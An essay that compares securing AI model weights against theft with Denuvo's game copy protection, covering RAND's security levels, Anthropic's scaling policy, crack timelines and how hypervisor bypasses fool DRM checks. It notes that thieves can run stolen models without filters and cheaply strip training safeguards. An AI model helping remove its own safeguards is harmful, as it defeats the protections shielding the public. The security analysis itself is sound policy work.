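The argument for protection that does not expire is that a developer who loses the weights also loses control over who uses them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes this loss for open releases. The developer of a closed model can block a customer who abuses it. Once weights are public, the developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall existing copies, which users can share with each other. According to Bernardi and colleagues, Meta's Llama model leaked online a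 week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

Most of this applies to stolen weights too, except that a thief may keep them private. A crack is useful to its makers mainly as something to give away. A government that steals a model would probably want to keep it secret, so fewer people would have the weights, but those people might be able to do more with them.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs on their servers. Somebody who runs a stolen copy can leave out the filters, and Bernardi and colleagues note that even a small team with the weights can cheaply remove some of the safeguards added in training. The thief misses later versions of the model, as a pirate may miss a game's patches, but this does not help the developer much, because the old version may be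 all that an attack requires.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, shows how much a thief saves by not having to train the model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

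RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. It defined five security levels, each including everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
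| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
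| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

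RAND lists on-premises deployment among five settings where weights need protection, but many of its proposed measures suit that setting badly. RAND wrote them for AI companies to apply in their own organisations, where they decide who enters the data centre and which employees may use the weights. A supplier whose model runs in a bank's server room has to leave much of that to the bank. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it offered outsiders its most capable models online instead, to keep control of the weights.

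The obvious objection is that permanent protection does not exist. A security level means, at best, that a system will probably stop a certain kind of attacker, and RAND points out that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than a single one. If a defence stops 19 out of 20 serious attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40 percent. In that sense, protection can only delay the theft of weights, which is what Denuvo's staff say about protecting games from cracks.

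But the two kinds of protection fail differently. A cracker already has a copy of the game to work on, while someone who wants weights from a well-defended data centre first has to get in, may never succeed, and risks discovery with each attempt. A model installed on a customer's machine is more like the game, at least if the customer is the thief.

RAND's position also amounts to protecting weights only for as long as their secrecy matters, since it says there is no longer any value in securing copies of a model that the public can download. People who favour using the buffer could accept that. They would disagree with RAND's interviewees mainly over how much cost and inconvenience the protection is worth.

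Another objection is that a competitor may learn how to build the model without stealing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, which are harder to isolate than weights. A competitor can pick up some of this knowledge from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In that case, locking the weights delays the competitor less than the owner expects. But a thief who learns only the method still has to pay for the training, which matters a great deal to a criminal gang and less to a large state.

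### What one developer has promised

Several developers have published policies that match security measures to what a model can do. Those of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how hard it is to promise lasting protection. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

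Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for any model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic itself promises protections for such a model at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

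ASL-3 is still a serious standard. Under the plans on Anthropic's policy page (2026), staff can reach the weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and the company plants fake weights as bait for intruders. But in May 2025 the company amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. That would leave a large gap in an on-premises deployment, because a customer's system administrators have the kind of access insiders have.

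Some people think even the recommended level is too low. The essay *The Checklist* proposes that companies with early transformative AI should withstand all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. A reader replied that because the essay expects such weights to be among the most sought-after resources in history, they would need more than SL5. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since by April 2026 it had started what it calls moonshot projects to find unconventional ways to secure its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its promise to maintain or improve ASL-3 has no end date, so it does aim for lasting protection, but against a narrower set of attackers than it expects the industry to face.

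### Counting only the harm that a theft adds

Kapoor and colleagues ask how much worse off an open release makes society, which they call its marginal risk. A fair assessment, they say, should name a specific threat and establish how large it was before open models existed and which defences were already in place. It should then give evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

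One of the seven, a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, warned about malicious uses of open models, including disinformation, deceptive emails and attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues reply that all of these existed already. They conclude that the studies by themselves do not demonstrate an added risk, not that such warnings are wrong.

Assessing marginal risk gives different results for different harms. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for tools that search software for security flaws, because attackers and defenders had long used such tools. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these images much easier to produce and the images had already hurt people. They also cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over an internet search in finding information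 relevant to biological weapons.

That last finding quickly became outdated. Toner quotes a later OpenAI document reporting that the company's models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and concludes that the buffer for that capability has already begun. The marginal risk of a theft therefore depends on which model is stolen and when, and an assessment of one generation of models is a poor guide to the next.

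Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open releases, but their reasoning also applies to theft, and it supports accepting a delay. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears C months after a supplier installs its own, and a thief obtains the supplier's weights after L months. The thief then has a lead of C − L months over the public, or no lead if L is at least C. If C is twelve, a lock that holds for three months leaves the thief a nine-month lead, and one that holds for twelve leaves none. On this reasoning, the supplier can stop worrying about misuse once the open-weight model appears, as a publisher can stop worrying about cracks once sales have tailed off.

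The difficulty is choosing what to compare the theft with. If five suppliers have similar models, each can truthfully say that the theft of its own would add little to the danger from the other four, and all five may then protect their models too lightly. Once a thief publishes stolen weights, that model is also freely available, so a later theft of a similar one appears to do no harm.

Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by allowing comparisons with a hypothetical situation as well as the present one, so an analyst could ask what a theft would add if all five suppliers guarded their models well. But someone has to insist on that comparison, and a supplier has a commercial reason to choose the more convenient one. Anthropic uses marginal risk in its decisions and has rules against abusing it. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models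 pose the same risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their framework covers only known kinds of risk. This limitation matters more for weights than for games, because a game publisher knows it will lose sales if a crack comes early, but nobody has a complete list of what people could do with a stolen model.

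### Where the positions divide

The disagreement is partly about whether the harm would build up gradually or come all at once. Piracy costs a publisher a little every day, so delaying a crack by a week always saves something. Misuse of a stolen model could work the same way if the thief is running a fraud. But it could also be a single attack that kills a great many people. In that case, a lock that held for eleven months of a twelve-month catch-up time might have achieved nothing, because the attacker needed only the last month. Someone who mainly fears fraud can therefore reasonably accept a lock that fails early, while someone who mainly fears a pandemic needs one that lasts the whole period.

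How long a delay must last also depends on the likely thief. For a terrorist group that could never train a model itself, it must last until an equally capable open-weight model is released. A large state could perhaps build its own model, so theft would mostly save it time and money, though a few months may matter a great deal in a close military competition. RAND's upper levels are meant to defend against such states, while Toner wrote about terrorists and other malicious actors and explicitly set aside competition between states.

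Other disputes are about quantities that someone could try to measure. Toner thinks of the lag between closed and open models in terms of months or years, and if it is closer to months, much weaker protection will be enough. Hohl's old doubt about whether anyone can calculate how long a protection will hold also applies to model weights, although estimates may be more reliable for encryption hardware than for obfuscated code. Finally, a supplier can warn others to prepare only if it detects the theft, and otherwise it may believe it still has time after the delay has ended.

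## How long protection has lasted

Game publishers have twenty years of evidence on how long protection lasts. The table lists seventeen games. All used Denuvo except *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory*, which used StarForce, an older system that checked for the original disc.

A crack that came out before the official release has a negative number of days. "39+" means the game was still uncracked after 39 days, when the last dated report appeared. "≤207" means a crack existed by day 207 and may have appeared somewhat earlier. A dash means there is no dated bypass.

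| Game | Release | First crack | Days | First bypass | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory (StarForce) | 28 Mar 2005 | 26 May 2006 | 424 | – | – |
| Dragon Age: Inquisition | 18 Nov 2014 | Dec 2014 | 14–30 | – | – |
| Just Cause 3 | 1 Dec 2015 | after 9 Jan 2016 | 39+ | – | – |
| Dishonored 2 | 11 Nov 2016 | by 6 Jun 2017 | ≤207 | – | – |
| Tekken 7 | 2 Jun 2017 | by 6 Jun 2017 | ≤4 | – | – |
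| Assassin's Creed Origins (with VMProtect) | 27 Oct 2017 | by 4 Feb 2018 | ≤100 | – | – |
| Shadow of the Tomb Raider | 14 Sep 2018 | 17 Nov 2018 | 64 | – | – |
| Hitman 2 | 13 Nov 2018 | 10 Nov 2018 | −3 | – | – |
| Resident Evil 2 | 25 Jan 2019 | 31 Jan 2019 | 6 | – | – |
| Anno 1800 | 16 Apr 2019 | after mid-May 2019 | 29+ | – | – |
| Assassin's Creed Mirage (with VMProtect) | 5 Oct 2023 | by 14 Sep 2026 | ≤1,075 | – | – |
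| Doom: The Dark Ages | 15 May 2025 | Mar 2026 | about 300 | – | – |
| Resident Evil Requiem | 27 Feb 2026 | 9 Apr 2026 | 41 | 27 Feb 2026 | 0 |
| Crimson Desert | 19 Mar 2026 | after 9 Apr 2026 | 21+ | 19 Mar 2026 | 0 |
| Pragmata | Apr 2026 | May 2026 | about 30 | Apr 2026 | −2 |
| LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight | 22 May 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 0 | – | – |
| Star Wars: Galactic Racer | 6 Oct 2026 | by 12 Nov 2026 | ≤37 | by 29 Oct 2026 | ≤23 |

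### Where the accounts disagree

*Dragon Age: Inquisition* was first cracked about two weeks after launch by some accounts, and a month after by Tom's Hardware's. The month may instead be how long the group 3DM spent on its first attempt to crack Denuvo, whichever game that was. On 1 December 2014, 3DM announced cracks for three games, including *FIFA 15*. Codex Gamicus, a fan-run encyclopedia, gives 23 September as the release date of *FIFA 15*, so that game's protection had lasted at least 69 days.

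Most discrepancies between sources are small. Techdirt's *Multiple Titles Using Denuvo Cracked On Release Day* (2017) reports that *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* was cracked within a day, while TechPowerUp gives two days. For *Metro Exodus*, PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019) gives four days and TechPowerUp's *Denuvo 5.6, Used in Both Metro Exodus and Far Cry New Dawn* gives five. The difference may be whether launch day is day zero or day one.

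How long protection lasted can depend on which release date is used. Buyers of special editions could play *Hitman 2* from 9 November 2018, four days before the official launch, and according to TechPowerUp the protection was cracked a day after they got it. The protection therefore lasted one day counting from early access, or minus three days counting from the official launch. Some accounts date the crack to December 2018, which cannot be right, since they also place it before the launch.

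Ubisoft began selling *Prince of Persia: The Lost Crown* for PC in January 2024 and released it on Steam that August, and voices38 cracked it in September 2026. DSOGaming counts two years of protection, starting from the Steam release. Counting from January adds almost seven months.

Mistaking a later crack for the first can overstate how long protection lasted by a decade. Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* includes *Metal Gear Solid V*, released in September 2015, among the games cracked on 5 and 6 September 2026. But DSOGaming points out that the Italian group CPY had already cracked it in late 2016.

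Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?* dates the crack of *Doom: The Dark Ages* to 2025, but tbreak's *Resident Evil Requiem becomes first 2026 game with Denuvo DRM cracked* places it nearly a year after that game's launch and only a month before the crack of *Requiem*. March 2026 fits tbreak's account much better, although it is only ten months after launch. The dates for *Requiem* are firm. Flores (2026), in *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2026*, counts 41 days from launch to crack, tbreak about six weeks, and DSOGaming a month and a half.

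The record for the newest game, *Galactic Racer*, is among the least certain. The publisher seems to have removed the Denuvo label from the game's Steam page before launch but kept the protection. DSOGaming noticed the removal and concluded that the protection had gone too, but in launch week PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars* described the game as protected and not yet bypassed. PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взломы для Star Wars* later reported a bypass by a group called ARTIFACT, and PlayGround.ru's *Voices38 взломал STAR WARS* reported a crack.

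### From weeks to hours, to years, and back

Two weeks of protection was unusually long in 2014. *Far Cry 4* launched without Denuvo on the same day as *Dragon Age: Inquisition*. A shop had let copies out early, so the group Reloaded was able to release a crack days before launch. Reloaded had also cracked *Mass Effect 3* a day before its release and *Battlefield 4* on release day.

By January 2016, the cracking group 3DM was close to giving up on *Just Cause 3*, which used Denuvo. Crackers broke *Inside* that summer after six weeks and *Metal Gear Solid V* by the end of the year, so Tom's Hardware is too generous in crediting the Denuvo of that period with about a year and a half of immunity. Still, *Dishonored 2* went uncracked for almost seven months.

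Within a few months, games protected by Denuvo were being cracked in days. Mitchell (2017), in *Both Tekken 7 and Dishonored 2 Cracked, Denuvo Continues to be Useless*, reported the end of that long run. By then, *Tekken 7* had lasted four days and *Rime* five. Techdirt gives four to nine days for several games released that summer. In September, *FIFA 18* and *Total War: Warhammer 2* were cracked on the day they came out. Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, called Denuvo probably the best system of its kind but added that crackers regularly broke it within a day. The same post mentions talk of a revamped version that might force crackers to start over.

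According to PC Gamer, protection in 2018 lasted 36 days for *Assassin's Creed Odyssey*, 63 for *FIFA 19* and 64 for *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*, although pirates could get *Final Fantasy 15* and *Hitman 2* before their official release. In early 2019 the times shrank again, to four days for *Metro Exodus*, six each for *Resident Evil 2* and *Far Cry New Dawn*, and thirteen for *Ace Combat 7*.

From 2020 to 2025 most games with Denuvo had no crack. How long the protection on some of them would last became clear only when they were cracked in September 2026. *Mortal Kombat 1* had held for about 1,082 days, *Persona 3 Reload* for some 31 months and *Star Wars Outlaws* for just over two years. All three beat the old record, set by StarForce on *Chaos Theory*. StarForce's maker counted 422 days, two fewer than the table, and in 2009 still called that a world record for a big-budget game.

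Protection on new releases lasted much less time in 2026. Between March and late May, voices38 cracked *Doom: The Dark Ages* ten months after its release, then *Requiem* after 41 days, *Pragmata* after about a month and *LEGO Batman* on its first day. OpenCritic's *Lego Batman Is The First Day One Denuvo Game Cracked In 2026* (2026) notes that *Mafia: The Old Country* was cracked on the same day as *LEGO Batman*. *Mafia* had been out for nine months.

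Bypasses were even faster. Hackers published the general method in December 2025, and it let pirates play *Requiem* within an hour of its launch and *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. According to Outlook Respawn, a bypass for *Pragmata* appeared two days before the game's release. Flores reports in *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games* that the number of games nobody had cracked or bypassed fell from 52 to zero in about a month.

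The summer and autumn were slightly better for publishers. *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* lasted more than a month before voices38 cracked it in August, and *Galactic Racer* lasted up to 37 days. But the cracks have continued. *Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reported one in early October for *Atomfall*, a game about eighteen months old. At the end of November, *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that the cracker was still releasing new ones, undeterred by Denuvo's lawsuit.

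### Denuvo with VMProtect

The case for layering protections rests largely on *Assassin's Creed Origins*. Ubisoft released the game a week after Techdirt described a run of same-day cracks. Ubisoft had wrapped Denuvo inside VMProtect, a commercial virtualization tool, and added the DRM from its own online store. The cracking group CPY took about 100 days, until early February 2018, to break the combination, at a time when other new games with Denuvo lasted two days at most.

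Nobody can say how much VMProtect, or any other change, contributed to the other 98 days, because at least three things changed and there is only one game to judge from. Denuvo was being revised at about the same time, and *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* and *FIFA 19* later lasted around two months each. Those two games may not be a fair comparison, since Tom's Hardware describes a VMProtect layer as part of Denuvo from around 2018.

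*Assassin's Creed Mirage* lasted ten times as long but is weaker evidence. *Mortal Kombat 1* came out sixteen days earlier, and both games were cracked in late summer 2026. If VMProtect had made *Mirage* much harder to crack, one would expect the two cracks to be further apart. Perhaps nobody seriously attacked either game until 2026, and the three years reflect a shortage of crackers more than the strength of the protection.

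The date of the *Mirage* crack depends on what counts as a crack. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) lists the game among those in the complaint Denuvo filed on 14 September, so voices38 had released a version by then. A week later, Kicevski (2026), in *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*, reported that the group RUNE had released a version with both protections removed. Kicevski adds that some people call voices38's recent releases bypasses, because Denuvo keeps running in the background. If a crack must remove Denuvo, *Mirage*'s protection lasted about 1,082 days, a week longer than if voices38's version counts.

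DSOGaming also used RUNE's version to measure how much the two layers slowed the game. Kicevski reports that on one very fast computer, the game averaged 212 frames per second with both layers and 218 without them, a difference of under three percent. The test used a low resolution to expose any extra work for the processor. The stutters that players had noticed appeared in both versions.

### How such a list misleads

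Lists of how long games took to crack make protection look weaker than it is, because they leave out the games that nobody has cracked, where protection worked best. Other games are missing from these lists because the publisher removed Denuvo, as Warner Bros did with *Mortal Kombat 11* and as Square Enix often does after six months, according to Notebookcheck. The protection on such a game may have lasted as long as the publisher wanted, but the game will never appear in a list of cracks.

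Grouping cracks by the year they appeared can cause the opposite mistake. Several cracks from 2026 are for games that were two or three years old, so the average time to crack for that year is very long, even though new releases were being cracked within weeks. Grouping games by release year is more useful to a publisher planning a launch.

Crackers also prefer famous games, which bring them more prestige and have more people waiting for a crack. Big games therefore tend to be cracked early, and some small ones may remain uncracked only because nobody has tried. The list of 52 uncracked games in spring 2026 included *Madden* football games and a board game based on the cartoon *Demon Slayer*. The table above is also skewed towards famous games, and towards record short and long times, because reporters write about those.

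Pirates sometimes don't have to defeat the protection at all. PC Gamer gives zero days for *Devil May Cry 5*, but a publisher's mistake had let pirates obtain a program file without Denuvo, as also happened with *Rage 2*. An early pirated release may also not work properly. Reloaded put out a version of the first *Assassin's Creed* a month before its launch in 2008, but it was unfinished and crashed. The working crack took more than another month.

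Headlines often fail to distinguish cracks from bypasses. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* says in its text that many of those games had only been bypassed, which in the early months of 2026 meant turning off important Windows security features. Six weeks after pirates had bypassed the protection on *Requiem*, tbreak called it the first game of 2026 to have its protection bypassed. Dates taken from such headlines may be wrong by the entire time the protection lasted.

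Some people could pirate a game even when it had no crack or bypass. Outlook Respawn describes groups on Discord and Telegram that lent out accounts or activated legitimate copies remotely, so that people could play offline without paying. Each copy took somebody's time, which limited how many there were, but figures for the time to crack don't include them.

PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* (2026) reports that voices38 needed nine or ten days on average to crack a game. Its headline gives 33 games (the summary below it gives 39) for the 294 days from 14 October 2025 to 4 August 2026, or about one game every nine days. The figure is therefore apparently the average gap between one cracker's releases, and doesn't measure how long the games had been on sale.

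### A survival estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They cannot enter a date of death, but leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which treats such cases as censored: each one counts among the survivors for as long as somebody was watching, and then drops out without counting as a death. If d_i games out of n_i still under observation fall on day t_i, the estimated share that survives beyond day t is

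S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_i / n_i), taken over all days t_i up to t.

Of the sixteen Denuvo games in the table, thirteen have a crack date and three are censored: *Crimson Desert* after 21 days, *Anno 1800* after 29 and *Just Cause 3* after 39. The example calculation treats each upper limit as the actual time and uses 14 days for *Dragon Age: Inquisition* and zero days for *Hitman 2*.

| Day | Games still under observation | Cracked that day | Estimated share surviving |
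|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | 81% |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 75% |
| 14 | 12 | 1 | 69% |
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 61% |
| 37 | 8 | 1 | 53% |
| 41 | 6 | 1 | 45% |

On day 30, for instance, nine games were still under observation and one was cracked, so the surviving share fell from 69 percent to eight ninths of that, or 61 percent. The share first drops below half on day 41, so the estimated median is 41 days. The median for the thirteen cracked games alone is 37 days. Including the uncracked games adds only four days, which is less than the uncertainty in several of the dates.

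The choice between the naive and Kaplan-Meier medians would have mattered much more a year earlier. At the end of September 2025, four of the eleven Denuvo games in the table then on sale would have been censored, including *Mirage* and *Doom: The Dark Ages*, which were still uncracked. The naive median would have been 14 days and the Kaplan-Meier median 100. If *Dragon Age* took a month to crack rather than two weeks, the medians would have been 30 and 64 days, still far apart. The gap nearly closed in 2026 because the old games were finally cracked.

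None of these medians is a forecast. With so few games, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the 41-day median runs from 14 to 207 days, and that interval assumes a random sample, which these games are not. The method also assumes that games are as hard to crack as the rest when reports on them stop. *Just Cause 3* breaks that assumption, because the last report on it came from crackers who were about to give up. Most importantly, the estimate pools games from good and bad years for Denuvo, while a publisher about to launch a game cares about the current version.

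The median also depends on what counts as failure. If bypasses count as well as cracks, the median falls from 41 days to two or three weeks, and five of the sixteen games failed by the end of launch day. Four of those five came out in 2026. The only other 2026 game of the sixteen, *Galactic Racer*, used an updated version of Denuvo. It had not been bypassed two days after launch, but its protection lasted at most 23 days.

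## What makes the delay long or short

A game with Denuvo stays uncracked until somebody with the right skills decides to crack it and succeeds. For most of the past decade very few people had those skills, so the time to crack depended heavily on who was active. Since December 2025 it has also depended on a bypass that needs far less work for each game.

### A handful of crackers

In 2018, Voksi, who led the cracking group Revolt, described working on a new version of Denuvo. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* quotes Voksi's first reaction: "The obfuscation was insane, I had no idea what to do." Voksi spent two months, with short breaks, working out how that version checked the computer's hardware. The resulting tricks did not quite work on the next version, which was more heavily obfuscated. But that summer Voksi broke an even later version, which crackers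 called 4.9++, and pointed out that several other games used the same protection or a closely related version.

Cracks often come in clusters after a long silence, which would make sense if most of the effort goes into understanding a new version. In spring 2026, voices38 still described a proper crack of *Doom: The Dark Ages* as complex and slow work, according to TechSpot. In September, Sobiraj (2026) judged in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. Voices38 released five cracks together that month after a pause of 21 days, which averages about four days per crack if they were all made in that time.

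Tom's Hardware says cracking takes a rare mix of technical skill, stubbornness and free time, especially for people who do it unpaid. By its count, apparently only two people worked on Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, first Empress and then voices38. At times there may have been nobody, since Outlook Respawn dates the return of traditional cracking to the end of 2025.

Such a shortage can leave games uncracked however weak their protection. Denuvo protects 60 to 70 games a year, according to its product manager. Until August 2026, voices38 released a crack about every nine days, or roughly 40 a year. By a rough calculation, a third or more of the new games would have gone uncracked for lack of time even if voices38 had ignored older ones. In practice voices38 spent much of their time on old games, so how long a new game stayed uncracked depended partly on its place in one person's queue.

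A second cracker working at the same speed would close the gap. Notebookcheck reported in September 2026 that another cracker had returned and cracked *Far Cry 5*. However, that game dates from 2018, and crackers first broke it within three weeks, so the new crack is weak evidence that the second cracker can handle current versions of the protection.

A supplier of model weights cannot count on the same shortage. Game crackers mostly choose their own targets and work in their spare time, but a government that wants a particular model can hire a team to work on it.

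### What happened when Voksi stopped

In July 2018 Bulgarian police arrested a 21-year-old man and seized his computers, and the website of the piracy group Revolt began redirecting visitors to the country's interior ministry. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Piracy group Revolt taken offline as Denuvo sues its leader Voksi* quotes a post in which Voksi said Denuvo had brought a case. Voksi had offered a peaceful settlement to the company, which replied that the prosecutor would have the final word. He announced that the cracking was over and hoped someone else would continue.

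Some of Voksi's knowledge seems to have been lost for a few months. TechPowerUp reported that autumn that *Monster Hunter: World*, *FIFA 19* and *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* remained uncracked, and that all three used version 4.9, which was closely related to the one Voksi had broken in the summer. Meanwhile, a group that called itself FCKDRM had cracked *Mega Man 11* and *Football Manager 2019*, which used the newer version 5.2. The newer version may have been cracked before 4.9 because FCKDRM had to start from the beginning and chose the latest version, while nobody had taken over Voksi's work on the older one. But the crackers assigned the version numbers themselves, and two games with the same number may have differed in ways that affected how hard they were to crack.

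Any benefit Denuvo got from the arrest was temporary. Crackers broke *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* in November, and by early 2019 they were again breaking new releases within days. The arrest may have given Denuvo half a year of longer delays at most, and probably less, because the company also strengthened its product in 2018, which must explain some of them.

### False answers from below the operating system

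In December 2025 a collective called MKDev released a proof of concept of the hypervisor bypass for the game *Persona 5 Royal*, with documentation of how it worked.

A processor gives different software different privileges. Games run in ring 3, which has the fewest, and the core of the operating system runs in ring 0. A hypervisor has more control than either, so engineers informally call its level ring −1. Hypervisors have ordinary uses, such as running several operating systems on one computer. To do this, a hypervisor can intercept certain instructions, including one that programs use to identify the processor, and return a different answer. The program has no direct way to check where the answer came from. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) explains that the bypasses intercept Denuvo's instructions in this way and return false data.

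Suppose a token works only on a computer with the fingerprint 7F3A, and a pirate's computer would produce 91C2. If the hypervisor answers the game's hardware queries with the first computer's details, the game calculates 7F3A and accepts the token.

Denuvo hides its checks differently in each game, but they all have to get their information from the same few kinds of processor and the same operating system. A hypervisor that falsifies that information for one game can therefore do most of the job for the next. Each game still needs some work, but TorrentFreak puts it at hours, compared with the months that a conventional crack could take.

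The result was a class break. TechSpot wrote in the spring that the group DenuvOwO was releasing tens of new bypasses every day. That pace can't have lasted long, because few unbroken games were left. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* soon reported that crackers claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets. Games that had held for a year or more, such as *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, were bypassed along with new ones. According to TorrentFreak, the method also defeated other companies' DRM.

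### Why pirates had to switch off Windows security

At first, users had to give up important Windows security features to run the bypass. Windows can run on top of its own hypervisor, Hyper-V, which protects some security features even from malicious software that has reached the core of the system. The bypass needs to put its own hypervisor in that position, so users had to turn off Hyper-V and the features that depend on it. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* lists these features, including Credential Guard, which isolates login details, and memory integrity, which keeps unapproved code out of the system's core.

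Windows also refuses to load drivers, the programs that control hardware, unless they carry a digital signature that Microsoft issues to identifiable developers. Anonymous crackers could not ask for one, so their users had to disable that check as well. The earliest version also required users to turn off Secure Boot, which verifies the software that loads when a computer starts.

With all these protections off, any malicious program could take over the computer and would be hard to detect. The hypervisor is a risk even if its makers are honest. An administrator of CS.RIN.RU, the forum where much of the development took place, warned users that a flaw in the hypervisor could give an attacker complete and undetectable access, even if they had compiled the hypervisor themselves from the published source code.

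These dangers slowed the spread of the bypass. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for a large audience, initially refused to carry any release that required people to disable security features, and said that no game was worth the risk. FitGirl relented once the bypass worked with Secure Boot on, but labelled every such release and promised to replace it with a conventional crack if one appeared. Even then, a careful player had to run a script, restart the computer, play, and then reverse the process. Computers with Intel processors often ran the games slowly or crashed.

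So demand for conventional cracks continued. Pirates had already been able to play *Resident Evil Requiem* for almost six weeks when voices38 cracked it, but Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil Requiem* treated the crack as a second blow to Denuvo and noted that it ran much better than the bypassed version. Van der Sar says voices38's releases are popular because they leave Windows security alone. A launch-day bypass may therefore hurt sales less than a launch-day crack, though it is hard to say how much less. Tom's Hardware suspected that many players would not bother to turn the protections back on, which suggests that much of the audience was not very worried about security.

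The crackers were also working to remove the inconvenience. In April a member of MKDev known as KiriGiri said the bypass should soon become almost as easy to use as an ordinary crack. They were still working on it in July, when PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO работают над запуском гипервизор-взломов как обычных кряков* described plans for a version that would not need a restart.

### Whether Irdeto's countermeasures held

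Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, responded in a statement that TorrentFreak published on 31 March 2026. He said the company was already preparing updated protection for the affected games and that the changes would not slow them down. He also said Denuvo would not move into ring −1 or deeper into the core of Windows to counter the bypass at the level where it runs.

That left it with indirect methods. TorrentFreak suggests looking for traces of an unfamiliar hypervisor in the processor's identification data, or measuring how long certain instructions take, since interception adds a small delay. Neither method is conclusive. Many honest customers run Windows on Hyper-V, so finding a hypervisor doesn't show that someone is using the bypass, and a hypervisor that can falsify identification data may be able to hide the added delay too. KiriGiri has argued that Denuvo will never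 be able to detect the bypass properly because it runs below Windows. That may be right, but a company that sells delay doesn't need a permanent solution if every new check delays crackers by several weeks.

FitGirl thought Irdeto might require a new licence ticket every day. This would annoy paying customers, who would need an internet connection to keep playing, and crackers might find a way round it.

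The first signs were discouraging for Irdeto. The *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* apparently had somewhat tougher protection, but according to TechSpot it delayed DenuvOwO by only a few days instead of a few hours. In April, pirates had *Pragmata* before it went on sale.

*Star Wars: Galactic Racer*, released on 6 October, was a better test. PlayGround.ru credited Irdeto with improving Denuvo for this game, and its later article *ARTIFACT выпустили крякфиксы для гипервизор-взломов с последней Denuvo* describes the improvement as protection against the hypervisor. The protection held until the end of October, when ARTIFACT began testing an updated hypervisor. A day later, ARTIFACT released bypasses for *Galactic Racer* and *Planet Zoo 2*.

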